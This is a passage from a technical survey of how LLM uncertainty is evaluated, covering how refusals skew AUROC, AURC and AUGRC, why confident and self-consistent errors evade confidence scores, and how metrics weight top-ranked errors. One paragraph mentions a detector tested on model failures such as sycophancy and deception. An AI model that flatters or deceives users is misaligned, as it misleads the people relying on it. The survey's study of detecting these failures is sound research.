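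*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found losses like these when it tested models on specialist examination questions in Spanish and English. With a confidence threshold of 0.90, GPT-6 Luna withheld 37 answers in Spanish and 45 in English, but only three of the Spanish answers and four of the English ones were wrong. The threshold therefore discarded 75 correct answers to avoid seven errors. The study could count these losses because this was rejection, in which the model answers and the threshold then withholds the answer. If the model had refused those questions itself, an answered-only metric would have left them out, and the score would not have shown the loss.

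*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss when a model was told to refuse questions about images if the evidence was insufficient. On questions that the image could not settle, the share of correct refusals rose from 33.2% to 93.8%. On answerable questions, the share of correct answers fell from 37.5% to 6.1%. This drop is visible because the paper reports the two groups separately. An AUROC computed only on answered questions would have been based on the few answers that were left. The paper's own AUROC instead measures how well answerable questions are separated from unanswerable ones.

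### When too few errors remain

A model that refused all 40 questions it would have got wrong would have no answered-only AUROC, because there would be no errors to pair with the correct answers. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) computes AUROC within each document of a test set and has a similar problem with 100 documents that each contain questions of only one class. It treats the AUROC of these documents as undefined, not zero, and keeps their questions in its other estimates.

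AUROC is unreliable when there are only a few errors. With five errors, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers AUROC by 0.20. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* reports AUROC only when there are at least five correct and five wrong answers. Such minimums are sensible, but they can bias an average over several models or datasets, because the excluded cases may be the ones where the model refused nearly every question it would have got wrong.

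### Comparing methods on the questions both answered

The answered-only rule tests two methods on different questions if they refuse different ones. In the table above, the version that refuses the easy errors gets 0.50 and the version that refuses the confident errors gets 1.00. Where both versions answer, they give the same answers with the same scores, so the results differ only because different questions remain.

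An evaluator can remove this difference by keeping only the questions that both methods answered. For the version that refuses 20 questions at random and the one that refuses the easy errors, this shared set contains, on average, 48 correct answers and 16 confident errors, and each version gets an AUROC of 0.50. They should tie because they use the same score. But the score's AUROC is 0.50 only on the shared set, and on the full 100 questions it is 0.75.

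The shared set can also become useless for computing AUROC. If one version refuses the easy errors and the other refuses the confident ones, both answer only the 60 questions they get right, and AUROC is undefined without errors. Adding more methods makes the set smaller. If each method independently refuses 20% of questions at random, five methods share 33% of the questions and ten share 11%. Adding a method can also change the results of all the others, because its refusals remove questions from their tests.

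*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) illustrates how much dropping questions can change a metric, although it dropped them for a reason unrelated to refusals. It sampled several responses per question and compared two metrics on the same set. One metric needs both right and wrong responses to a question, so the study dropped every question that a model always got right or always got wrong, leaving 865 of 1,290 combinations of model and question. The other metric, a concordance index, measures ranking across different questions. For one certainty score, the index fell from 0.740 on the full set to 0.666 on the smaller one. The score itself did not change, but the two index values describe different populations of model-question combinations.

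The problem is smaller when all the methods score the same answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) generated one answer per question with Qwen3-14B and had several scorers rate it. They left out invalid responses and those in which the model had already abstained, which kept 1,784 of 2,000 trivia questions and 349 of 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set based on search queries. The model's own P(True) score had an AUROC of 0.779 on the trivia answers and 0.648 on NQ-Open, compared with 0.852 and 0.787 for a scorer trained to predict correctness. Neither scorer could gain from skipping hard questions, so these comparisons are sound. However, they cover only the questions that Qwen3-14B gave valid answers to, which were about 70% of those from NQ-Open.

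### Risk–coverage curves that stop early

AURC has a related problem. If the evaluator leaves refusals out of the ranking, the risk–coverage curve stops at the share of questions the model answered and never reaches full coverage.

If a model has an error rate of 40% and random confidence scores, its curve is flat on average and the area under it is 0.40. If the model refuses 20% of questions at random, the curve stops at 80% coverage and the area falls to 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32. Lower is better, so the model seems to have improved by a fifth even though its confidence scores discriminate no better. If it refused 90% of questions, the area would be 0.04.

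Dividing by the coverage reached corrects this case, since 0.32 ÷ 0.80 is 0.40 again. Some definitions already include this division. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) computes the error rate among the k most confident answers for every k from 1 to n, then averages these rates. If n counts only the questions the model answered, this average equals the area divided by the coverage.

The division assumes that the refused questions resemble the rest. For the 100-question example, the results are as follows.

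| Questions refused | Area up to the coverage reached | Area divided by that coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 20 at random | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| The 20 easy errors | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| The 20 confident errors | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 20 it would have got right | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Up to 80% coverage, the model that refuses the easy errors has the same curve as the model that refuses nothing, flat at a risk of 25%. Beyond that, the curve of the model that refuses nothing also includes the easy errors, and its risk climbs to 40%. Dividing the area by the coverage doesn't restore the missing end of the refusing model's curve, so its AURC is 0.25, against 0.27 for the model that refuses nothing. The refusals therefore make AURC look slightly better, although they lowered the answered-only AUROC from 0.75 to 0.50.

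Real curves show how large this effect can be. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) ranked the answers of two models, Qwen and Jais, by the gap between the model's two most likely options. It reports the full AURC and the error rates at several levels of coverage. The last two columns below are estimates from those figures for a model that refused the fifth of questions it was least certain about.

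| Model and language | AURC, all questions | Area up to 80% coverage | Divided by 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.249 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.440 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Jais, English | 0.529 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.616 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Without the division, Jais in Arabic would get 0.48 after refusing a fifth of the questions and seem better than Jais in English, which gets 0.529 at full coverage. The division restores the right order, but it leaves a gain of about 16% for Qwen in English and 3% for Jais in Arabic. Qwen's confidence score was better at finding errors. In English, about 65% of its least certain fifth of answers were wrong, compared with 44% of all its answers. For Jais in Arabic, the figures were 73% and 69%. So the better the confidence score is at finding errors to refuse, the more of the artefact remains after the division.

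Judging by the same figures, AUROC often seems to change much less than in the invented example. If the answers within each fifth are treated as tied, Qwen's AUROC in English is about 0.73 with or without the least certain fifth. Refusing that fifth would remove low-scoring correct answers as well as low-scoring errors, and the two effects roughly cancel. In the example, AUROC fell to 0.50 only because the refusals removed errors and no correct answers.

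When coverage is tiny, even selective risk is not very informative. Terven and colleagues found that, at their stricter threshold, the filter based on the model's own score released two of 2,000 trivia answers. Both were correct, so its selective risk was zero. The trained scorer released 20.9% of the answers with a risk of 11.3%. On NQ-Open, the first filter released one answer, which was wrong, so its risk was 100%.

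Comparing methods at equal coverage keeps the result from depending on where each method stops answering. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on the same model's answers at coverage levels from 10% to 90%. Each score can reach any of these levels because the researchers reject responses with a threshold. But they grade every response as correct or incorrect, and a response counts as answered if its score passes the threshold. If the model says "I don't know" and that response scores high enough, it would therefore count as a wrong answer.

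### What recent papers do

Exact-match grading, which counts refusals as errors by default, is still in use. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) applies it to systems that retrieve documents as they reason. The paper's own confidence score is the share of sampled responses that agree with the main one, so a question the model always refused would count as an error with full confidence. Setiawan's zero-confidence rule for AURC also keeps abstentions in the ranking.

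Leaving refusals out requires a grader that can recognise them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) used two language models to sort responses into answers, abstentions and claims that the question is unanswerable. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defined AUROC over correct and incorrect answers, and tested its grader, gpt-oss-20b, on 300 outputs. The grader marked a wrong answer or an abstention as correct once, while the other models tested did so 8 to 21 times. Hedged answers are harder to classify. Wen and colleagues put abstention on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial abstention in between, so an evaluator using that scale must choose a cut-off before excluding any responses.

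Sometimes the model answers but the confidence score is missing. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) asked 33 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions and requested a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. When the software found no number in a response, it filled in 50. The study removed these 985 records before computing AUROC, which is better than treating the 50 as the model's own estimate. But 980 of them came from one model, GPT-oss-120B, and amount to about 65% of its questions. Its AUROC is therefore based on far fewer responses than most other models', and the responses with a stated confidence may not be typical of the rest.

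*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) studies systems that answer from retrieved passages. Its GPS score is undefined for some questions, so the paper computes the score's AUROC only on the others and reports the number of usable cases separately. Readers can see from that number how much of the test the AUROC covers, but not how GPS would have ranked the missing cases. When fewer than about 50 cases are usable, the paper treats the AUROC as evidence about individual examples.

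*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum coverage instead. The paper tests Jev, a model that returns probabilities for questions about a text, as a detector of failures such as sycophancy and deception. Its AUROC comparisons include only scoring strategies that cover at least 90% of the items. For F1, a metric that balances missed failures against false alarms, it counts an abstention as a judgement that no failure occurred. A 90% minimum limits the selection effect, but the effect can still be sizeable. In the 100-question example, leaving out ten easy errors lowers AUROC from 0.75 to 0.67, and leaving out ten typical confident errors raises it to 0.83.

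An evaluation also needs a rule for invalid outputs. When Terven and colleagues let a model decide whether to answer, they count an empty or truncated response as an error. When a separate filter decides, they reject invalid responses and count them as abstentions. The same invalid output can therefore raise one system's selective risk but only lower another's coverage.

### Which refusals each convention favours

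The errors in these conventions are easiest to see by comparison with the AUROC the score would have if the model had answered every question, which is 0.75 in the example. Counting refusals as bottom-ranked errors gives the right figure when the model refuses only its easy errors, but too high a figure when it refuses at random or refuses questions it would have got right. The answered-only AUROC is right on average when refusals are random, but too low when the model refuses its easy errors. Both conventions give too high a figure when the model refuses its confident errors, because the refusals, rather than the score, keep those errors from ranking high.

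For AURC, stopping the curve without dividing by coverage favours almost any refusal. In the example, only the model that refused questions it would have got right did worse than the model that refused nothing. Dividing by coverage removes the advantage of random refusals but still favours a model that refuses the questions it is least certain about.

An evaluator can't tell from the answers alone which kind of refusals a model makes. Suppose the results contain 60 correct answers, 20 confident errors and 20 refusals. The model may have refused 20 questions it would have got wrong, or 20 it would have got right. The recorded answers and confidence scores could be identical in the two cases, and so each of these metrics would be too.

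## Why uncertainty scores miss confident errors

In the 100-question example, 20 errors were assumed to have the same confidence scores as correct answers. Real models make such errors too. Every common confidence score measures how strongly the model favours its answer, so the score will be high if training has led the model to strongly favour a wrong answer.

Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, and assigns 95% of its probability to a common misconception and 5% to the right answer. The misconception's token-probability score is 0.95, which a well-learned fact might also get. If an evaluator draws ten samples, the chance that all ten repeat the misconception is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Evaluators often sample at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. This raises the misconception's share to 99.7% and the chance of ten identical samples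 to 97%. When all ten samples are identical, semantic entropy is 0, the value for complete certainty.

Stated confidence also tends to be high for confident errors, because the same network produces both the answer and the confidence score. Whatever made a misconception a likely answer can also make it look right when the model reviews it, and nothing in the prompt contradicts it. P(True) has the same weakness. A classifier trained on activations can do better because it learns from graded examples, but only if the activations for confident errors differ from those for facts.

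In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy averaged close to zero even for wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The mean over five samples was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. Entropy's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers trained on activations.

### How many errors an AUROC can hide

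The weighted mean used earlier for refusals also works for two kinds of error. Suppose a share f of the errors ranks at chance against correct answers, and the rest rank below every correct answer. Then

AUROC = f × 0.5 + (1 − f) × 1 = 1 − f/2

At an AUROC of 0.75, the score can fail to distinguish up to half of all errors from correct answers (f = 0.5). If it ranks the other errors less than perfectly, f must be smaller to give the same AUROC.

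*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results and finds that AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. By the formula, up to 60% of errors could be invisible at an AUROC of 0.70, and up to 30% at 0.85.

A middling AUROC can come from errors the score cannot detect or from moderate overlap between right and wrong answers at every level of confidence, and the difference matters to an operator. Yona and colleagues simulated the second case, with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. The error rate could be cut to 5%, but only by discarding 52% of the correct answers. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers with the same initial error rate, 125 of the 250 errors are indistinguishable from correct answers and the score fully separates the other 125. AUROC is 0.75, slightly better than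 in the simulation. Rejecting the detectable errors leaves 125 errors among 875 answers, or 14%. A stricter threshold removes correct answers and confident errors in equal proportion, so the error rate stays at 14% and no threshold reaches 5%.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that missing knowledge could not explain. They asked the model each question six times, once taking the most likely token at every step and five times sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They kept the questions for which the model consistently gave the reference answer, then asked them again with a short text in front of each. One text was a child-like request for help with a school project. The other, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who needed only 50% to pass a test.

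When the model now answered wrongly, the researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between that token and the second most likely one, and semantic entropy. They counted an error as certain if its certainty passed the threshold that best separated errors from correct answers. They calculated this threshold on equal numbers of errors and correct answers. With the natural proportions, correct answers would have dominated the calculation and lowered the threshold, so more errors would have counted as certain.

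Between 10% and 40% of the errors passed. Instruction-tuned models had higher certainty scores on their errors. After the child-like text, about 20% of errors from the base version of Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9.

Confident errors also occurred without the odd prompts. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with more natural prompts, including 56 that imitate ordinary requests and that annotators rated as neutral. Some other prompts told the model to be accurate. After one of them, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from "polar bear" to "Arctic fox". Models gave wrong answers to about 4% to 14% of the questions they could answer, depending on the model, the prompts and the dataset. With the ordinary requests,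 9% to 43% of those errors were certain.

These percentages come from a small subset of questions. Mistral 7B gave the reference answer all six times for 31% of questions from Natural Questions, a set drawn from search queries. When given an ordinary request, it got about 9% of those wrong, and about 40% of these errors had a high first-token probability, which amounts to roughly 1% of all questions. The model never gave the reference answer for another 64%, and both studies excluded such questions when they looked for confident errors. A model can also be confidently wrong when it lacks the knowledge, so 9% to 43% is not the share of confident errors among all errors.

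*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested whether confident errors were random noise by checking whether the same questions produced them under different prompts. It measured overlap as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. For Mistral on trivia, with token probability as the measure, the overlap was 28%, against 5% for randomly chosen errors. The weakest result was for Llama on Natural Questions with semantic entropy, 7% against 3%. Random fluctuation can't produce this pattern. The overlap doesn't prove that confident errors form a separate class, though, because a question that gets a high first-token probability with one prompt will often get one with another.

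The other control, in *HACK*, tested whether the model actually had the knowledge. *HACK* added a vector to the model's activations to move them towards the average for correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% of those on trivia questions it had never answered correctly. The vector adds no outside facts, so the difference suggests that the six-answer test does measure something about the model's knowledge.

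Existing remedies did badly on confident errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, methods that withhold uncertain answers let a considerable share of these errors through because the model's certainty was above the threshold. The method that measures disagreement among samples did worst. *HACK* also covers methods that don't use an uncertainty score. Prompts that tell the model to reflect on its answer were among the methods that caught the smallest share of confident errors. Classifiers on the model's activations caught the most, and training them on extra examples of confident errors improved the result by 1% to 5%.

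### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied a broader class of errors, which included those where the model could not give the right answer under another prompt as well as those where it could. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5, and they called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. They built one test set in which every error was self-consistent and another in which none was, and measured how well each method separated the errors from correct answers.

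The table gives the range of AUROC across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. The classifiers in the last four rows take activations as input. "Second model" means that another model also processes the answer, and a classifier on that model's activations contributes to the score.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
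| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Classifier, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same with a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |
| Classifier, trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same with a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy is the best of the three untrained methods on ordinary errors in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but the worst on self-consistent errors in six of them. This failure follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. If every such error has an entropy of 0, it ties with the correct answers that also have 0 and is ranked as more certain than the rest. AUROC is then half the share of correct answers with zero entropy, so it can't exceed 0.5. The few values slightly above 0.5 mean that some of these errors did not score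 exactly zero. The drops for the other methods are more informative, because Tan and colleagues did not use those methods' scores to select the errors.

A benchmark that mixes both kinds of error hides the difference. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on the others. If each kind made up half of the errors, the overall AUROC would be about 0.67. Tan and colleagues removed refusals before computing AUROC, so counting refusals as errors did not affect these results.

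Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Across Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, the number of these errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with size. Other errors became much rarer, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on clinical questions and found that the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, had the best AUROC for semantic entropy despite its low accuracy. In obstetrics and gynaecology, it answered about 51% of questions correctly, but its scores separated right from wrong answers better than any other model's. Some larger models were more accurate but had a lower AUROC, which they attribute to the models' overconfidence on their few errors. This is consistent with confident errors making up a larger share of the errors in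 more accurate models, but the study did not count confident errors separately.

### Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

Some of these errors may be correct answers that were graded as wrong. If the answer key is wrong and the model gives the right answer every time, an automatic grader will record a self-consistent error, even though the model's high confidence is justified. The same happens when a question has two acceptable answers and the model consistently gives the one missing from the key.

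Tan and colleagues compared 300 of their automatic grades with human ones and found one disagreement, but this doesn't show whether the answer key was correct. Two other results from the study give better evidence about the key. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. If Qwen had been right and the key wrong, the larger model should often have agreed with Qwen. The ceiling formula gives a similar limit, because correct answers mislabelled as errors should rank at chance against other correct answers. The best classifier scored 0.933 on Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent trivia errors, so at most about 13% of them could be mislabelled, unless the classifier had learned to recognise questions with faulty keys.

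In *HACK*, the answer key is less of a worry than exact-match grading, because the model had already given the reference answer six times. A manual check of 40 supposed errors found one that was essentially correct. Even a rate of 1 in 40 could matter, because a correct answer in different words will usually have high confidence, so the grading mistakes would collect among the certain errors. If 20% of errors are certain and all the mislabelled answers are among them, one in eight certain errors is mislabelled. With only 40 cases, the true rate of mislabelling could be as high as about 13%, in which case most of the certain errors might be mislabelled. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* handles this problem better. Its filters removed 10% to 45% of the errors because of synonyms, shared word stems, small spelling differences and similar grounds for doubt, and 10% to 40% of the remainder were still certain.

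Neither those filters nor the overlap between prompts rules out ambiguous questions. A model could give one acceptable answer to such a question six times and a different one after a new prompt, with high certainty each time. Changing the prompt would not remove the ambiguity, because it is in the question itself. To measure it, people would have to read the certain errors one by one.

All ten models that Testoni and Calixto tested scored between 27% and 35% on clinical questions about speech and language pathology, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Several of the same models scored around 90% on clinical psychology. The low scores could come from a subject that is too hard for all ten models or from errors in the answer key, and an uncertainty benchmark would treat both cases the same way.

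### How refusing can raise the share of confident errors

Teaching a model to refuse when it is unsure mostly removes the errors that a confidence score could have caught. In the 100-question example, suppose training makes the model refuse 15 of the questions that led to easy errors and 6 that it would have got right.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 54 |
| Easy errors | 20 | 5 |
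| Confident errors | 20 | 20 |
| Error rate among answers | 40% | 32% |
| Confident share of errors | 50% | 80% |

The user sees fewer errors in total, and the number of confident errors has not increased. But each error the user sees is now much more likely to be one the score can't flag. By the ceiling formula, the AUROC of the remaining answers is at most 0.60.

Better training labels only partly solve this problem. If the labels come from semantic entropy, a self-consistent error is treated like a correct answer, and the model learns to keep answering. Replacing every wrong answer in the training data with "I don't know" covers confident errors too. But on a new question, the model still needs some internal sign that its answer is wrong, and the lower classifier scores in Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this sign is weaker for self-consistent errors.

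Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that models now express uncertainty more often, so the errors that remain are mostly confident ones. They re-evaluated 14 detection methods on two models and found that the methods flag expressed uncertainty more than confident errors. They call an answer confident if its wording expresses no uncertainty, whatever its token probability, which differs from the definition used for scores. They count a question as one of expressed uncertainty if the model never answers it correctly and expresses uncertainty under at least one of many test conditions, one of which invites the answer "I don't know". The finding therefore compares these questions with ones on which the model never expresses uncertainty or sometimes answers correctly.

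### What detects some confident errors

A second model helps because different models tend to make different confident errors. In Tan and colleagues' tests, adding one raised AUROC on self-consistent errors in every combination of model and dataset, and larger second models helped much more. For Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, the classifier on its own activations scored 0.825. Adding a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. The classifier on the 70B model alone scored 0.874, so most of the gain came from having a larger model judge the answer. An operator able to run that model on every answer might prefer to have it answer the questions.

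Classifiers on activations need less compute, and Kim and colleagues also found internal signals more informative than output-based ones for errors that persist under every rewording. However, these classifiers are difficult to use outside their training data. In Tan and colleagues' tests, classifiers trained on trivia and used on science questions, or the reverse, still scored 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors, but both sets consist of short factual questions.

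Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested a harder transfer. They trained detectors on RAGTruth, where a model answers questions, writes summaries or turns structured data into text, and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages. AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55 over all tasks, close to chance. Even the good results on RAGTruth were suspect, because a detector could score well by recognising the task. For Llama 2 7B, annotators had marked 86% of the data-to-text responses as hallucinations, compared with about half of the others. A rule that flagged every data-to-text response and nothing else got 0.71, about the same as SAPLMA's 0.70. These tests covered all hallucinations in the datasets, not only confident ones, so they show a general weakness of the method.

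Rewording the question can reveal errors that resampling misses. Kim and colleagues asked each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if any of these variations produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses uncertainty. Among the semantic illusions, the median question got a correct answer in only 17% of paraphrases for Gemma and 13% for Llama. A majority vote over paraphrases would therefore usually return the wrong answer, but an operator could notice the problem from the disagreement. The wrong answers in a confabulation may also differ between paraphrases, but if they don't, rewording won't reveal the error. About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels, though further rewordings can still change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion.

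Retrieval is the natural remedy for a false claim learned in training because it brings in facts from outside the model. To save time, some systems retrieve only when the model's uncertainty is high. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes one that uses entropy to decide. Wrong answers generally had higher entropy than correct ones, but common misconceptions had low entropy, so the system skipped retrieval where it was most needed. Retrieving for every question avoids this problem but takes longer, and it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Setiawan's models often answered from misleading passages, and Kim and colleagues found that confabulations were the hardest errors to correct, even with external knowledge.

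## How much each metric charges for a confident error

No common confidence score catches every confident error, so a comparison of scores depends on how heavily the metric penalises the errors each score misses. In a ranking of 100 answers, AURC penalises an error at the top about seven times as much as one in the middle. AUGRC, a newer metric meant to replace AURC, penalises the top error only twice as much as the middle one.

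### The charge for one error

Suppose an evaluator ranks n answers from most to least confident, and one error is at rank k. AURC is the average selective risk over all n levels of coverage. While the operator keeps fewer than k answers, the error costs nothing. When the operator keeps t answers, with t at least k, the error adds 1/t to the selective risk. Its total charge is

charge in AURC = (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n) ÷ n

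AUGRC uses generalised risk, which divides the number of errors kept by all n questions instead of by the t answers kept. The error adds 1/n at each of the n − k + 1 levels of coverage that include it, so

charge in AUGRC = (n − k + 1) ÷ n²

For 100 answers, the charges are as follows.

| Rank of the error | Charge in AURC | Charge in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0519 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0419 | 0.0099 |
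| 10 | 0.0236 | 0.0091 |
| 50 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Moving an error down one place in the ranking lowers AUGRC by 0.0001, wherever the error starts. Moving an error from first place to second lowers AURC by 0.0100, which is more than the 0.0070 reduction from moving one from 50th place to last.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the weights for an unlimited number of answers. An error with higher confidence than a share G of all answers has a weight of −ln(1 − G) in AURC, and these weights average 1. The most confident tenth of answers therefore carries 33% of the total weight in AURC, compared with 19% in AUGRC, where the weight is proportional to G. The difference between the metrics grows with the test set. An error at rank 1 adds 5.2 times as much to AURC as to AUGRC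 with 100 answers, and 9.8 times as much with 10,000.

### Equal AUROC with different errors

Each error lowers AUROC by the number of correct answers ranked below it, divided by the number of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If one error moves up past ten correct answers and another moves down past ten, AUROC stays the same. Two scores can therefore have the same AUROC even if they rank their errors very differently.

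The table shows three invented scores, each for 100 answers. Scores X and Y are for the same model's answers, and score Z is for answers from a slightly less accurate model.

| Score | Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 98, 99, 100 | 96% | 0.75 | 0.0106 | 0.052 |
| Y | 73, 74, 75, 76 | 96% | 0.75 | 0.0106 | 0.012 |
| Z | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72 | 95% | 0.71 | 0.0155 | 0.018 |

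An operator who keeps the top 50 answers publishes one error with score X and none with score Y, while one who keeps the top 90 publishes one error with X and four with Y. X and Y have the same AUROC and the same AUGRC, but the AURC of X is more than four times as high because of its single error at rank 1. Score Z has more errors than X and a lower AUROC, but its AURC is much better.

### The case for AUGRC

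Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed AUGRC to prevent results like the one for score Z. They set five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

1. It depends on both the model's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
2. It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
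3. Its ranking part reflects how many swaps separate the ranking from a perfect one.
4. It works with any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities.
5. It works with measures of error other than right or wrong.

By their assessment, AUGRC meets all five and AURC fails the second and third. AUROC meets the third and fourth but ignores accuracy. They use three toy rankings of 20 predictions to illustrate the problem with AURC. The second ranking has the same accuracy and AUROC as the first but a better AURC. The third also has a better AURC than the first, despite lower accuracy and a lower AUROC. One high-confidence error in the first ranking causes both results.

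For answers graded right or wrong, AUGRC follows directly from accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2

The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking, and the first is the penalty for ranking errors above correct answers. Traub and colleagues interpret the sum as the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. The formula actually gives half of that probability, so AUGRC can't exceed 0.5.

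The formula combines accuracy and AUROC into one number, so AUGRC adds no information to a paper that already reports both. AUGRC also can't show whether the errors are at the very top of the ranking or spread through the middle.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image-classification datasets. On five of the six, the top three scores under AUGRC differed from the top three under AURC. The rankings under both metrics were stable across 500 resamples of each test set, so chance variation in the test data is unlikely to explain the difference.

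However, part of the change comes from some training settings that were chosen separately for each metric. On BREEDS, a dataset of object photographs, a score called DG-PE came seventh under AURC and second under AUGRC on the original test set. When both metrics used the same settings, it came first under AURC and second under AUGRC. Some differences between scores are also very small. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, ten of the 13 scores had an AUGRC between 0.00338 and 0.00355.

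The most closely examined case comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. DG-Res, a score that a classifier learns during training, had higher accuracy and a better ranking than MCD-PE, which measures the entropy of predictions averaged over several randomised runs. MCD-PE nevertheless had the better AURC. The classifier with DG-Res made 446 errors, and four of them caused the first four peaks in its selective-risk curve. Under both scores, the most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images.

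One mislabelled image at the top of the ranking can add almost as much to AURC as 446 errors that the score ranks perfectly. With 10,000 test images, an error at rank 1 adds 0.00098, while all 446 errors would together add about 0.00101 if they were at the very bottom.

Grading mistakes can distort language-model benchmarks in the same way. In a test of 100 questions, one such mistake at rank 1 adds 0.05 to AURC but only 0.01 to AUGRC.

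### AUGRC when the model refuses

Counting refusals as errors raises AUROC but usually makes AUGRC worse, because AUGRC also depends on accuracy. In the earlier example of 60 correct answers, 40 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.70, AUGRC is 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40²/2 = 0.152. If the model refuses 20% of questions at random and refusals count as errors at the bottom of the ranking, the first term, which measures ranking, falls from 0.072 to 0.046. The second, which measures accuracy, rises from 0.080 to 0.135, so AUGRC worsens to 0.181.

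The table extends this to other refusal rates. In the last column, refusals do not count as errors and the curve stops at the coverage the model reached, but errors are still measured as a share of all 100 questions.

| Refused at random | AUROC, refusals as errors | AUGRC, refusals as errors | AUGRC, refusals free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.181 | 0.097 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
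| 90% | 0.99 | 0.443 | 0.002 |
| 100% | undefined | 0.500 | 0 |

If refusals count as errors, a model that refuses everything gets the worst possible AUGRC, the same as a model that answers everything wrongly. But AUGRC is supposed to measure undetected errors, and a user who reads "I don't know" has not been misled. If refusals carry no penalty, refusing everything is optimal. To avoid both extremes, an evaluator has to decide how heavily to penalize a refusal relative to a wrong answer.

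AUGRC with refusals counted as errors distinguishes good refusals from bad ones better than AUROC does. In the other earlier example, with 60 correct answers, 20 easy errors and 20 confident errors, AUGRC is 0.140 if the model refuses nothing. Refusing 20 questions at random worsens it to 0.174, and refusing 20 questions the model would have got right worsens it to 0.220. Refusing the confident errors improves it to 0.080. AUROC improves with all three kinds of refusal.

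Refusing the 20 easy errors leaves AUGRC at 0.140, though. Those errors were already at the bottom of the ranking, and replacing them with refusals changes neither their rank nor their label. AUGRC therefore does not reflect that the user now sees 20 refusals instead of 20 wrong answers.

### Excess AURC and the prediction–rejection ratio

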